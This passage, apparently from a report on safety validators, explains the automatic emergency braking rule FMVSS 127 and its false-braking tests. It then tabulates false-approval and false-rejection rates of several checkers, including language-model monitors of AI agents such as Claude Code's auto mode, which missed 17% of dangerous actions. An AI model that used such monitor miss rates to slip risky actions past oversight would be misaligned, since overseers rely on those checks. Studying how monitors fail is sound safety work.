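US regulators have since written a limit on needless braking into Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which will make automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars and other light vehicles. An emergency braking system resembles a validator with a veto, except that it overrules a human driver instead of a planner. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, a vehicle has to pass two tests at 80 km/h in which there is nothing to brake for:

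- **Steel plate.** The vehicle drives over a steel plate 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, of the kind that covers holes in the road during construction.
- **Passing between vehicles.** It drives through a gap of 4.5 metres between two stationary test vehicles.

In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to any deceleration from the driver's own braking. Testers run each test with and without the driver braking.

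The tests check whether a vehicle brakes needlessly for a steel plate or a gap, but they don't measure how often it brakes needlessly on the road. A system that braked for 1 in 20 of these plates or gaps would still have an 81% chance of passing four independent runs. The test track also has no overhead signs or bridges, so a system that brakes for those could pass. The rule's tests for missed dangers are more thorough and include stopped, slower and braking vehicles at various speeds, as well as pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

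The rule also bars manufacturers from giving drivers a control that disables the system, except in police vehicles. But manufacturers may let the system deactivate while another vehicle system that would interfere with it is running. That wording might still allow an arrangement like the one in Uber's test car.

NHTSA adopted the rule in May 2024 and partly granted petitions to change it that November. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarifies the requirements for warning signals and corrects an error in one pedestrian test. As of August 2026, the rule applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. VBOX Automotive, which sells vehicle-testing equipment, wrote in early 2026 that the rule was being challenged in a federal appeals court but that the deadline had not changed.

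### The cases side by side

The percentages in this table cannot be used to rank the systems because they count different things. For example, SPARQ's two rates are per plan, while Redoubt's are per scenario. None of the published results includes a dependence ratio based on equally difficult plans from two sources.

| Case | Kind of checker | Shared with the planner | False approvals | False rejections | Not reported |
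|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet | Hand-written rules | Scene description | No rate; 4.6 collisions per 1,000 simulated miles remained | No rate; fallback in control for 7.9% of road time | Both error rates per plan |
| LARC | Geometric proof | Obstacle positions | 0 of 21, all made up | 27 of 139 | Any unsafe plan from the planner |
| SPARQ | Trained network | Scene description and map | 8% | 8.1% | Results with a real perception monitor |
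| Redoubt | Trained network | Scene encoder and planner's confidence | 5%, fixed by the threshold | 58% to 63% for collisions | False alarms of the combined system |
| Waymo's validation layer | AI-based, details unpublished | Possibly the decoder's signals | Not reported | Not reported | Number of vetoes, fallback, training data |
| RAD-2 | Learned scorer without a veto | Starting weights and training runs | No rate; 23.4% of selected clips ended in a collision | None possible | How well an absolute threshold would work |
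| Terrosi and colleagues' monitor | Hand-written, lidar only | No sensors | 27% of crashes at the first stage, 46% at the last, with twice the usual pedestrians | Early alerts counted, but did not stop the car | Crashes that needless braking would cause |
| AeroEval's trajectory validator | Language model | The same model by default | 3 of 12 | 0 of 3 | Miss rate on another model's flights |
| Claude Code's auto mode, original version | Language model | Model family | 17% of 52 real actions | 0.4% of 10,000 actions | Dangerous actions that nobody noticed |
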